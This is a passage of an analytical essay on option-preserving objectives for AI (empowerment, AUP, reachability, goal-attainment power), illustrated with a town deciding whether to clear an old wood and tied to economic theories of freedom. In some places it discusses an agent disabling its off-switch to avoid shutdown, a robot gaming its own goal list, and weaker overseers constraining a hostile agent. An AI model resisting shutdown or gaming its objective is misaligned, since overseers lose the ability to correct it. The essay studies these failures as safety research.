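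*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice explicit by using a matrix to select which parts of its future state an agent tries to control. In the paper's simulation, a flock of 125 agents, each maximizing its own empowerment, splits into two bands that head in opposite directions. In an earlier model by other researchers, each agent tried to keep as many different views as possible within reach, and the agents lined up and stayed together. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that what counts as an option affects how the group moves.

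The list of actions also matters. Turner and colleagues object in passing that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". They give no example, but one is easy to construct. A robot on an open floor can stay put or step to any of four neighboring squares, so one action can take it to 5 squares, giving it an empowerment of 2.32 bits. In the middle of a closet three squares wide and three deep, it can also reach 5. If the designer redefines one action as two such steps, the robot can reach 13 squares on the open floor (3.70 bits) but only 9 in the closet (3.17 bits). A robot that was indifferent between the two places now prefers the open floor.

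### Random goals that worked

The best evidence that the choice of auxiliary goals in AUP is harmless comes from experiments that used random goals. Turner and colleagues created each goal in their grid worlds by assigning every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They used 30 goals by default, but five were enough to keep the agent from irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. They argue that if goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of them before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

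So few goals were enough because they all concern the same small room. A crate stuck in the corner rules out every state in which the crate is anywhere else. For each random goal, every state is equally likely to be the one that satisfies it best. If an action makes half of all states unreachable, each goal has an even chance of losing its best state, and the chance that five goals all keep theirs is 1 in 32. Nearly every goal depends on where the crate can go, so it hardly matters which goals the designer happens to draw.

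*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states, where the earlier levels had dozens. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earns reward for building gray patterns or removing red cells, and can easily destroy fragile green patterns, which don't count toward its reward. The side-effect score measures how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from the one they would have reached undisturbed.

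This time the penalty used a single auxiliary goal. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a neural network to compress what it had observed into one number. That number, whatever it represented, became the reward for the auxiliary goal. The table compares the resulting agent with one that learned the same way without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
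|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These results are impressive for a goal that nobody designed, but the goal was only loosely random, because training had given the network some structure. The researchers also tried a plain random projection, which turns the image into a number without training. It cut side effects by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells, but only slightly in the other three.

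In the grid worlds, adding goals had reduced side effects, but in SafeLife the method did poorly with more than two. Turner and colleagues again suspect that goals are correlated. This would explain why one goal can be enough, but not why four or eight do worse than one. They leave that question open, and suggest that the penalty may have worked partly by helping the agent learn its task.

The SafeLife experiments also included an agent that lost reward for every cell that differed from its starting value, which comes close to counting every difference. In the tasks where nothing else moved, it did about as well as AUP on side effects or better, but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it moved erratically and usually earned no reward.

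### A vase, a bucket and a chemical plant

Nothing is very far away in a grid world, but in larger environments the method can miss distant effects. Alexander Turner himself gives the example of a vase on the other side of the planet. If the agent does something that breaks the vase, its ability to pursue its auxiliary goals barely changes, so the penalty is close to zero, even though the owner has lost the vase for good. In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues warn more generally that an agent's auxiliary values may not reflect its distant effects.

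Drawing more random goals would not help much. Five goals were enough for the crate because they all depended on the same bottlenecks in the agent's surroundings, but the distant vase isn't a bottleneck. A designer could add a goal about the vase, but that would bring back the list of individual harms the method was supposed to replace. This gap matters less for catastrophes, because an act that damaged the whole planet would very probably change the agent's abilities too.

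Stuart Armstrong's example of a bucket of special water shows that harm can be just as hard to detect at close range. Suppose a robot can save time by tipping the bucket into a nearby pool. If the water came from a tap, the robot can refill the bucket and nobody will mind. If it was a carefully prepared mixture, refilling the bucket from the pool won't replace what was lost.

Both spills count as reversible if the model records only whether the bucket is full. If it records the water's exact composition, refilling the bucket from the pool reverses neither spill, because tap water also differs from pool water. The designer has to know what the water was for to get both cases right.

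Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the measure of side effects encourages harm. An AI system runs the plant and earns reward for producing quickly. It can choose among many reactions with different waste products, some harmless and some toxic, and the designers penalize it for the total mass of waste compared with an idle plant. If one reaction gives off a kilogram of poison and an equally fast one gives off ten kilograms of oxygen, the system chooses the poisonous one. Making the penalty larger or smaller doesn't help, because any penalty on mass favors the lighter waste until it becomes so large that the plant shuts down.

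Defenders of option-preserving objectives can fairly reply that mass was a bad choice and that a measure of options would do better, because poison in a river stops people from fishing there. But that measure counts the harm only if the model includes the fish and some goal depends on them. Lindner and colleagues also point out that some side effects are good. If the plant's system found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, it should use it, but a penalty on all change would discourage this. The designers can write their views about good and bad changes into the goals, but they might get those views wrong, which was the original problem.

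### Which goals people might have

Measuring goal-attainment power requires a list of goals that people might have. Heitzig and Potham set a coverage condition on this list: every state must belong to at least one possible goal. They describe the condition as very weak, and the town example shows how weak it is.

Take a list with only two goals, "open land", which Wood and Fields both satisfy, and "Housing". Every state belongs to a goal, so the list passes. From either Wood or Fields, the town already has open land and could have Housing in a year, so its power is

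$$\log_2\left(1+0.99^2\right)\approx 0.99$$

bits in both cases. With separate goals for Wood and Fields, clearing the land reduced the town's power from 1.57 bits to 1.19. With the shorter list, clearing costs nothing. A list whose only goal is "anything at all" also passes, and then every state scores zero and the system has no reason to preserve anything.

Heitzig and Potham hope that designers can derive the list of goals from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. This would require no data about particular people, but goals that few people write about might be missing. In an appendix, they warn that mistakes or manipulation could distort the list, for instance by splitting some goals more finely than others or by making some much broader. They suggest treating each possible state as a goal instead of using a separate list. Somebody building the world model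 would still have to decide whether old forest and plantation are different states. They conclude by calling for independent attempts to break the approach, and mention the model's level of detail and the choice of goals as places where "wishful thinking" could enter.

### Influence over things nobody wants

Heitzig is also one of the researchers who worked out how these measures are related. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, consider a robot helping one person whose goal it does not know. Between empowerment and goal-attainment power they place a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how many bits an observer would learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

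$$B(s)\ \le\ I(G;\xi\mid s)\ \le\ \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

The middle term is goal revelation, where $G$ is the person's goal and $\xi$ is the sequence of states that follows the current state $s$. The right term is the person's empowerment, and the left term, $B(s)$, is a guaranteed minimum that rises with goal-attainment power.

The minimum exists because when people usually get what they pursue, their goals are easy to guess from the results. The maximum exists because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so the results cannot reveal more about the goal than the actions can convey.

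Neither inequality holds in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this for empowerment with a robot that chooses between two interfaces for a person who has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The first interface is a board of seven switches that only flip, and the person cannot reach any goal while it is active. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 choices per step and $8^3=512$ possible histories. With the second interface, the switches do not work, but the person can reach one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which gives 13 possible histories.

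| Interface | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 9 bits | 0 bits | none |
| Assistance | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | all four |

A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment picks the switchboard. Two switches would be enough, since they allow 27 histories, and adding more widens the gap without limit. But calling the switchboard useless depends on the list of four goals. A piano is also a board of switches, and someone who wants to play it would want the extra keys.

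The other counterexample concerns goal revelation. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and a working interface delivers the one they want 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal. If the interface is rewired so that pursuing either goal produces the other, an observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the person wanted. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person's chance of getting what they want falls from 90% to zero. An assistant that maximized this measure would have no reason to prefer the working interface.

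The proof assumes that the person keeps acting as before. Anyone with two buttons would soon learn to press the other one, but residents who decide about their land once in a generation would have far less chance to learn how the effects of their choices had changed.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then checked how often the measures disagree in environments that weren't designed to make them disagree, using 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions, each with random chances of leading to five outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best state in 57.8% of the environments. Goal revelation and the minimum based on attainment agreed in 41.8%.

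The paper compares this with a coin flip, which is right about the percentages but understates the agreement, because with 50 states to choose from, the measures would agree by chance only 2% of the time. On average, the state with the highest guaranteed minimum also ranked above 96% of the states for goal revelation. So the measures roughly agree in worlds where every outcome is something a person might want and no wires have been swapped. Agreement weakened as the researchers added goals and actions, and they note that useless switches or swapped wires could eliminate it.

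They conclude that only a measure of attainment can guarantee that people keep the power to reach their goals. But that measure depends on the list of goals, and they warn that a robot maximizing it can game the choice of list. They discuss this problem and a possible repair in a companion manuscript. Suppose the town's planning system can revise its own list. After building Housing, it replaces the single goal of having houses with eight goals, one for each color of front door. If the residents can repaint their doors within a year, the town's power rises from 0 to 2.97 bits, nearly twice what it was with the Wood, even though the residents have gained only a choice of door color.

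## How options are counted and weighted

The eight door colors raised the town's score because goal-attainment power counts each goal separately and equally, so having a red front door counts as much as having a wood. Equal weighting looks neutral because any other weighting needs a reason. Economists have studied it since the 1980s in a debate about how to measure freedom, and the difficulties they encountered also appear in the AI measures.

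### Why counting is hard to avoid

In this literature, a menu is a set of options from which a person picks one. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer, and proposed three axioms:

- No choice: all menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- Expansion: adding a second option to a one-option menu increases freedom.
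- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing it from both, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks menus purely by the number of options on them.

The usual illustration uses a train and some cars. By the no-choice axiom, a traveler who can only take the train has as much freedom as one who can only take a blue car. If each can also take a red car, they remain equally free by the independence axiom, so a train and a red car offer no more freedom than a blue car and a red one. Swapping options one at a time in this way shows that any two menus of the same size offer equal freedom. By the expansion axiom, two options offer more freedom than one, and adding the same further options to both sides shows that a longer menu always offers more freedom than a shorter one.

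Most people would say that the traveler with the train has more choice than the one who can only choose the paint, and Pattanaik and Xu agreed. In their summary they call counting a "naive principle", and Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) report in *Ranking Sets of Objects* that many others also found it too naive. The theorem is therefore most useful as a reason to doubt one of its axioms.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the other axioms and found that the no-choice axiom is the one that makes the ranking ignore what the options are. If the axioms require only that an extra option never reduce freedom, they also allow a ranking in which all menus tie. If they allow a strict ranking of two menus to become a tie when the same option is added to both, they also allow a ranking that counts options up to some cap and ignores the rest. None of these rankings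 depends on what the options are. Foster thinks the no-choice axiom is reasonable for someone who has no information about the quality of the options, but hard to defend for anyone who does.

### A grant for the town

Suppose the government offers the town a one-time grant. If the town clears the Wood for Fields this year, the government will pay for roads and drains that allow houses in any of eight layouts. Without the grant, the town can afford only one of those layouts.

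The choice that leaves the town more options depends on how options are counted. If the town keeps the Wood, it can have Wood, Fields or Housing within ten years. If it takes the grant, it can have only Fields or Housing in that time, because a new wood takes 60 years to grow. Keeping the Wood therefore leaves more options, 3 to 2. But if each layout counts as a separate option, taking the grant leaves more, 9 to 3.

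The AI measures also change. In the table, a state counts as fully reachable if the town can reach it within ten years, and as unreachable otherwise.

| | Layouts count as one option | Each layout counts |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment if the town keeps the Wood | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Empowerment if it takes the grant | 1 bit | 3.17 bits |
| Relative reachability penalty for the grant | 0.33 | 0.10 |
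| The same penalty if gains count too, as in AUP | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Listing the layouts separately reverses the ranking by empowerment, even though the land and the grant stay the same. It also weakens the relative reachability penalty, because the Wood is now one state in ten instead of one in three. If gains count as well as losses, the penalty becomes more than twice as large, because the town gains seven layouts.

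Nor is there any natural number of layouts. An architect could produce a ninth by moving every house a meter to the left.

### Repairs that look at what the options are

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom by counting options, arguing that freedom depends on what people want. He thought it absurd to say that someone who may only hop home on one leg has the same effective freedom as someone who may only walk. In another example, which Foster adapts from Sen, two menus count as equal because each has three options, although everyone considers the options on one great, terrific and wonderful and those on the other bad, awful and dismal.

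The simplest fix is to judge a menu by its best option. This deals with both of Sen's examples, but it gives no value to anything a person doesn't choose. In Foster's example, a graduate named Jill wants to be a civil engineer. By this standard, she is no worse off if engineering is the only career open to her. The method also requires knowing what people want, which option-preserving objectives were supposed to make unnecessary. For example, the best menu for a resident who loves the Wood is the one that includes it, while the best menu for a family that needs a particular layout is the one that comes with the grant.

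Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed asking instead what a reasonable person might want in the same position. An option adds to freedom if at least one such person would prefer it to everything else on the menu. Pattanaik and Xu later ranked menus by the number of options that some reasonable person would put first. If all reasonable people agree on which layout is best, the eight layouts count as one and keeping the Wood wins 3 to 2. If some might want a shared courtyard and others step-free paths or large gardens, the grant can win 9 to 3. Barberà and colleagues point out that Jones and Sugden assume a set of reasonable preferences without explaining how to identify it.

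Foster shows that counting a menu's options and judging the menu by its best option are extreme cases of one method. The method counts all the options that a menu could replace without loss, whichever of the admitted preferences a person turns out to have. If only one preference is admitted, this ranks menus by their best option. If every conceivable preference is admitted, no option can stand in for another, so the method just counts the options on the menu. Counting each option once therefore assumes that every preference is possible.

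The economist David Kreps gave a different reason for valuing a long menu, which is that people don't know what they will want when they choose. Later work used a theorem of Kreps's to recover the possible preferences from a ranking of menus. This works if adding options never makes a menu worse, and if an option that improves a menu also improves every smaller menu contained in it. But more than one set of possible preferences can fit the same ranking, so even a complete record of which menus people prefer wouldn't settle which future wishes a system should prepare for.

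It is also possible to count differences instead of options. Suppose each layout after the first counts as some fraction $d$ of a new option. The grant then gives the town $2+7d$ options, and beats the Wood's 3 if $d$ is greater than one seventh. This matches the intuition about the cars, but somebody has to measure how different two options are. To a walker all eight layouts are just houses, while a wheelchair user may find that two of them differ more than Wood and Fields do. (Whether any measure of freedom can avoid such judgments is a question on which the philosopher Ian Carter and Sugden disagree.)

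All these methods also take the menu as given, regardless of why an option is missing. Barberà and colleagues discuss a person who cannot become a footballer. One could argue that the person loses more freedom if the state bars Black players than if a physical disability rules out the career, but the same option is missing from the menu in both cases.

### Equal weights as a forecast

Kenneth Arrow turned Kreps's idea into a calculation by giving each possible preference a probability and valuing a menu by how good its best option will be on average. Foster notes that this method can reduce to counting options if every ranking of them is equally likely. Each option is then equally likely to be the favorite, so only the number of options matters.

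Equal weights are therefore a prior, meaning probabilities that someone assigns before seeing any evidence. The town has ten possible outcomes: Wood, Fields and eight layouts. Suppose each is equally likely to be the only one the residents turn out to want. They then have a 30% chance of being able to get the outcome they want if they keep the Wood, and a 90% chance if they take the grant. These figures are the option counts, 3 and 9, divided by ten.

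This prior gives an 80% chance that the residents will want some kind of Housing, and the only evidence for that figure is that there are eight Housing plans. If the three land uses are equally likely instead, and the layouts share the probability for Housing, the chance is 71% with the Wood and 67% with the grant. The two priors lead to opposite decisions, although each assigns equal probability to its options.

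Counting options also assumes that an outcome close to the desired one is worth nothing. A family that wants a house would usually accept one with the wrong layout. Even if the ten outcomes are equally likely, keeping the Wood is the better choice if the wrong layout is worth more than about 86% of the right one.

The proof by Ji and colleagues that empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt uses a prior of this kind. An agent has a set of plans, learns how much reward each state will bring, and picks the plan that does best. Before that, the reward for each state is random and independent of the others, with an average of zero. If $J$ is the reward the agent can expect from its best plan, and $I$ is the information its choice of plan carries about its future state, then

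$$J\ \ge\ \frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.5\,I,\qquad c\approx 0.8$$

Here $I$ is measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each), and its largest possible value is the agent's empowerment. The reasoning is that plans carry information only if they lead to different futures. If the futures differ, random rewards will usually make one better than another, so the agent benefits from being able to choose.

This works because the rewards vary equally in every direction, so any difference between futures is likely to matter. If the rewards vary more in some directions than in others, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the square root of the smallest variance. If they never vary in some direction, the guarantee is zero, so an agent can have high empowerment and gain nothing from it. This could happen in the town if residents disagree only about whether to have a wood, because the grant gives them 3.17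 bits of empowerment but no way to satisfy anyone who wants one.

The paper's example in which more empowerment comes with less ability to adapt also uses an even prior. An agent in one place can reach either of two outcomes with certainty, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. In another place it can aim at any of three outcomes, and it hits its target 77% of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two. The second place gives it only 0.57 bits but a higher expected reward, about 0.95 against 0.80.

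This comparison depends on how the rewards are scaled. In the paper's example, the variance of each outcome's reward equals the number of outcomes, so each of the three outcomes has more at stake than each of the two. With equal variances, the expected rewards are 0.55 and 0.56, and the place with more empowerment is slightly better after all. (The paper's general point survives, because raising the 77% to 80% makes the second place better again.)

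Ji and colleagues chose that scaling so that splitting a state in two would not change the results. If every state had the same variance, splitting each state into two equal halves would halve the variance of a plan's total reward. The scaling cancels this effect by giving each half a larger variance. But this works only if every plan divides its time between the halves in the same proportions. The town's plans would differ in which of the eight layouts they chose, so the correction wouldn't remove the problem in that case.

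Heitzig and Potham mention that their measure could avoid equal weights by replacing the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by how likely each goal is. The system could update those probabilities as it learned about people. Most of the eight layouts would then count for little, since few residents would care strongly about them. But the measure could no longer be called agnostic about goals, because the system would have to estimate what people want.

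### How much reliability is worth

The original form of Heitzig and Potham's measure includes an axiom called neutrality, which closely resembles the no-choice axiom. Under neutrality, a person's power depends on how attainable the various goals are, not on which goals they are. If a town could always have clean water and never a fountain, swapping the two would leave its power unchanged. Together with an independence axiom and two technical conditions, neutrality requires the measure to add up the same function of attainability for every goal. When a person can attain each of $k$ goals for certain, the score is $\log_2 k$, which ranks menus exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem does.

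The exponent $\zeta$ matters when attainment is uncertain. Heitzig and Potham require it to be greater than 1, which they derive from another axiom, that moving attainability from a harder goal to an easier one increases power. This reverses a familiar principle of inequality measurement, that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement. With an exponent of 2, raising a goal's chance from 80% to 90% adds more than three times as much to the sum as raising another goal's chance from 20% to 30%. A system with limited resources would therefore tend to help people with what they can already nearly do. One argument for this is that people plan around what they can rely on, but someone whose goals are all unlikely to be attained would get little help.

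Their main argument for the value 2 is symmetry. Suppose $k$ outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does. With an exponent of 2, the score is $-\log_2 k$, the negative of the score for someone who can choose any of the outcomes. The symmetry is elegant, but it has no bearing on how much risk people want to take. In the town, suppose the residents can be sure of everything except the layouts that come with the grant. With an exponent of 2, the grant scores higher if each layout has more than a 50% chance of working out. With an exponent of 3, the chance must be above 63%.

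The exponent also determines how long a menu the system offers. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who makes mistakes and is $e^{\beta_h}$ times as likely to pick the intended option as any particular other one. The number of options that maximizes the person's power is

$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

Empowerment sets no such limit, but this formula still allows many mistakes. If the person is ten times as likely to pick the right option as any given wrong one, and the exponent is 2, the robot offers nine options and the person gets the one they wanted only 56% of the time. With three options they would succeed 83% of the time, but their score would fall from 1.47 bits to 1.06. An exponent of 3 would shorten the menu to four or five options and raise the success rate to between 71% and 77%. Which menu is better depends on what is on it, because few people would accept a 44%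 error rate for medicines, even if they would for sandwiches.

### Options that people don't want

Adding an option that nobody wants is enough to make the axioms contradict each other. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk home than hop. Someone who can only hop gains freedom if they may also walk, but someone who can already walk gains none from permission to hop. By the no-choice axiom, being able only to walk offers the same freedom as being able only to hop. The last two claims imply that having both options offers no more freedom than being able only to hop, which contradicts the first. Jones and Sugden proved that this conflict arises whenever all reasonable people prefer one option to another.

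Adding a very good option can leave a person with less to decide. Sugden pointed out that choosing among three options may take a lot of thought if none is clearly best, and that adding an obviously better one removes the need for that thought. A patient comparing three treatments with different side effects would welcome a fourth with none. Someone who values choice because it exercises judgment, as John Stuart Mill did, has to count the fourth treatment as a loss in that respect.

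Whether adding a bad option does harm depends partly on who or what chooses. Foster notes that if the choice is random, adding a poor option can lower the expected result, and if an enemy chooses, adding options can make the result worse but never better. Counting options assumes that people fully control what they get. Foster credits the economist Walter Bossert with observing that this assumption rules out getting an undesirable option by accident.

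Goal-attainment power allows for accidents, but treats them all as failures to reach a goal. Picking the wrong sandwich counts as the same loss as picking the wrong medicine, unless the medicine also reduces what the person can do later. Heitzig and Potham rely on such later losses to deal with dangerous options. They argue, without a formal analysis, that a system that gives weight to a person's future power would provide the means of self-harm only if it expected the person not to use them that way. They expect it to be even less likely to provide the means to harm others, because their objective gives extra weight to people with little power. This argument covers killing and crippling, but not an insult or an hour of pain, which may leave nearly all of the victim's options intact.

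Temptation is harder to deal with because the person who has the option may want to lose it. For example, a gambler may ask a casino to bar him. If the list contains only two goals, gambling and keeping his savings, and he gives in half the time when he is trying to save, his power with an exponent of 2 is $\log_2(1+0.5^2)\approx 0.32$ bits. Once the casino bars him, he can only save, and his power is 0. A system that maximized his power would try to get the ban lifted. But if the list replaces "keep his savings" with two separate things he could do with the money, the ban raises his power from 0.58 bits to 1. Whether the system respects his request therefore depends on how many uses of money someone chose to list as separate goals.

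The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that more choice is not always better, even for people who choose well. Choosing takes time and effort, and people who could have chosen differently become answerable for the result. If a council has eight affordable layouts to choose from instead of one, for example, it can no longer blame the budget and has to explain its decision to the residents who wanted one of the other seven.

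These harms are real, but they give a system little justification for removing options for people's own good. To do that, it would have to judge which options are bad for them, which is the kind of judgment these objectives are meant to avoid. If the system could remove an option only when the person asked, it would protect the gambler without needing a theory of what is good for gamblers. This rule wouldn't help with options that endanger other people, because someone who wants to use a weapon won't ask to have it taken away.

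### Setting the scale factor

The right value for the scale factor $\beta$, which weighs lost options against task reward, also depends on how the options were counted. Suppose the council's system gets a task reward of 0.2 for taking the grant and is subject to the relative reachability penalty. To protect the Wood, $\beta$ has to be above 0.6 if the layouts count as one option, and above 2 if each counts separately.

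Turner and colleagues interpret this number as a belief about error in the task reward, which would mean that a designer who trusts the reward less should choose a higher number. But when an architect lists the layouts separately, the number has to more than triple, even though nobody's confidence in the council's revenue target has changed.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that AUP has no principled method for choosing the number to meet a safety target. They propose adjusting it through feedback while the system is working. Their method replaces the auxiliary goals with a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models, which score every action the main system is considering. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. After each step, the system learns how bad the result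 was, as a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and changes the scale factor, which they write as $\lambda$:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of bad outcomes that the user is willing to accept, and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 5%, one bad outcome raises $\lambda$ 19 times as much as one good outcome lowers it. If bad outcomes kept happening more than 5% of the time, $\lambda$ would rise without limit. But once $\lambda$ is high enough, the system always takes the baseline action. As long as that action is safe, the bad outcomes stop and $\lambda$ falls again, so the long-run rate cannot stay above the target. The proof doesn't depend on how situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

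Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, where weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent with hostile aims. On MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games that records ethical violations, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving the agent's reward. In both settings, the rate of bad outcomes came close to the target.

This improves on picking a number by hand, because a council could debate how often it is willing to let a decision go wrong far more easily than whether $\lambda$ should be 0.6 or 2. It would still have to decide what counts as going wrong and how much worse one loss is than another. The method also needs a safe baseline action, and doing nothing isn't safe for the driver of a moving car. Because the method adjusts $\lambda$ after losses, it suits an agent that makes thousands of small decisions, most of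 them repairable. It doesn't suit a one-time decision such as whether to clear the town's four-hundred-year-old Wood, because the trees would be gone before the loss raised $\lambda$.

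## The time horizon, and what waiting is worth

Whether the town can undo the loss of its trees depends on how long it is prepared to wait for new ones. In the three-state model the Wood grows back in 60 years, and the penalties for clearing it have so far used a discount factor of 0.99 a year. Other factors give very different results. These are the relative reachability penalties with the Wood as baseline:

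| Discount factor per year | Clearing the Wood for Fields | Building Housing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

A discount factor of 0.9 puts most of the weight on roughly the next ten years, and a factor of 0.99 on the next hundred. A planner who uses 0.9 treats a wood that takes 60 years to grow as almost entirely lost, and so rates clearing the land as about half as bad as building on it. A planner who doesn't discount at all counts clearing the land as no loss.

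### Reversible by when, and at what cost

The zero arises because reachability measures the loss of access to the Wood as a share of the future. That loss, $1-\gamma^{60}$, is exactly the fraction of the discounted future that passes without the Wood. Sixty years are nearly all of the future that matters to an impatient planner, but the fraction shrinks towards zero as the discount factor approaches 1. This is surprising because the total loss grows with the planner's patience. If the Wood gives residents one unit of enjoyment a year, then over 60 years without it they lose 10 units at a discount factor of 0.9, 45 units at 0.99, and 60 units without discounting.

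Krakovna and colleagues show that without discounting, reachability reduces to the chance of ever getting to a state, however long it takes. Losses that look permanent can then stop counting as losses. If each year there is one chance in a thousand that somebody finds a way to turn Housing back into Wood, somebody eventually will, so the undiscounted reachability of Wood from Housing is 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, it is only about 0.09. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that irreversibility comes in many gradations and that people may one day recreate extinct species. An undiscounted measure treats that possibility almost as if it had already happened.

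The effect of the discount factor also depends on the length of a time step. If a designer switches the model from yearly to monthly steps but leaves the factor at 0.99, the penalty for clearing rises from 0.15 to 0.33.

The penalty hardly depends on what a plan uses up, because reachability counts only the steps in the best plan. To get the Wood back, the town would have to buy out the farmers, replant, and leave the land alone for 60 years. If it had to save for five years first, the penalty would rise only from 0.15 to 0.16, even if it were saving money meant for its school.

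### How far ahead to look

Heavy discounting makes slow recovery look permanent, but it also hides slow damage. Suppose the system digs a drain that will permanently kill the Wood in 50 years. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare forecasts with and without an action and take a discounted average of the differences over all later steps. The lost access to the Wood then counts for 0.61 at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.005 at 0.9. So the factor that penalizes clearing most severely puts almost no penalty on the drain. Using separate factors for the length of plans and for the forecast, which the formulas allow, would avoid the conflict, but the designer would then have to justify two time horizons.

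Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single future moment, which is simpler but leaves out whatever happens later. To show how much a short forecast can leave out, they use an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If the agent compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, the difference is 1, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. If it compares disabling the switch with being off, the difference is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the factor of 0.996 they used. A version of AUP with a one-step forecast failed the off-switch test for this reason.

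The same experiments show how sensitive AUP is to its discount factor. At low values, an agent's ability to pursue a goal depends on the few squares around it, so every step changes that ability and incurs a substantial penalty. In the test with the crate, results were best at about 0.996. They got worse closer to 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the values of its auxiliary goals. The best discount factor therefore depended on how much training the agent had, as well as how far ahead anyone wanted it to look.

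In empowerment, the horizon is the number of moves the agent looks ahead. Salge and colleagues map the empowerment of a 100-square maze at different horizons. With a horizon of one move, an agent in a tiny room can score the same as one in an open field, since only adjacent walls matter. With five moves, scores range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent can reach between 11 and 46 squares, depending on where it starts. With 100 moves, it can reach every square from every other, so every square scores 6.64 bits and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another, as with a perfect memory.

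Empowerment measured over a short horizon can reflect the layout of the whole maze. Squares with high five-move empowerment tended to have a shorter average distance to all the other squares. But this relationship no longer holds when something important lies beyond the horizon, such as a box that the agent could push if it were nearer.

*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) shows how much more computation a longer horizon can require. An agent in a block world stands on a small platform surrounded by lava, and a narrow bridge leads to a much larger area. Crossing takes one particular sequence of four moves, so an agent that looked only two moves ahead would have no reason to set out. A ten-move horizon is long enough, but with 12 actions per move there are about 62 billion sequences to check. The agent started toward the bridge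 in 2% of runs when it sampled sequences at random, and in 52% with the best search method. An agent with a long horizon may therefore still act as if it had a short one, because its search can miss the sequences that matter.

When the number of steps is fixed, adding a single year to the horizon can also change the result abruptly. With a 59-year horizon, the town can reach two land uses from Fields, so clearing the Wood lowers its empowerment by 0.58 bits. Extending the horizon to 60 years puts all three land uses within reach, and clearing no longer lowers empowerment.

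### Asking again before acting

Heitzig and Potham use two discount factors. The first applies to people and sets how much less a goal counts for somebody who has to wait for it. The second applies to the system and sets how much weight it gives people's later power compared with their power now. In the town, the first works much like the factor in reachability. Clearing the Wood reduces the residents' power by 0.53 bits when this factor is 0.9, by 0.38 bits when it is 0.99, and by almost nothing as the factor approaches 1.

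Their axioms rule out a value of exactly 1 for either factor. They justify this for the human factor by saying that goals can become irrelevant while people wait. For the system's factor, they rely on an axiom called impatience, under which power counts for more when it comes earlier. This assumption is common in economics, but someone who thinks their grandchildren's choices matter as much as their own would reject it.

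The human discount factor determines how often the system double-checks an order. In the paper's model, a person wants either A or B and makes a mistake 10% of the time. The system decides in advance how many confirmations to require. It obeys if the person confirms every time; otherwise the person starts again. The last three columns below give the discounted chance that the person gets what they wanted, which is what the system maximizes.

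| Confirmations | Right result in the end | Average steps | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.99 | Factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 | **0.810** | 0.891 | 0.899 |
| One | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.768 | **0.964** | 0.985 |
| Two | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.662 | 0.958 | **0.995** |

The first confirmation prevents most mistakes, and the second prevents most of the rest but takes more time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the system does best to obey at once. At 0.99 it should ask for one confirmation, as in the earlier example, and at 0.999 it should ask for two. The system doesn't always ask more questions when people make more errors, because people who make many mistakes also fail to confirm orders they meant.

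The length of a step matters here too. If the town discounts at 0.99 a year and each confirmation takes a day, the formula gives an order followed by four confirmations, which seems a reasonable procedure for felling an old wood.

The calculation assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, like a slip of the finger. But a council that has misjudged housing demand will keep confirming the order every day for a week. Extra chances to say no won't help unless it learns something in the meantime.

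### What a year of waiting can buy

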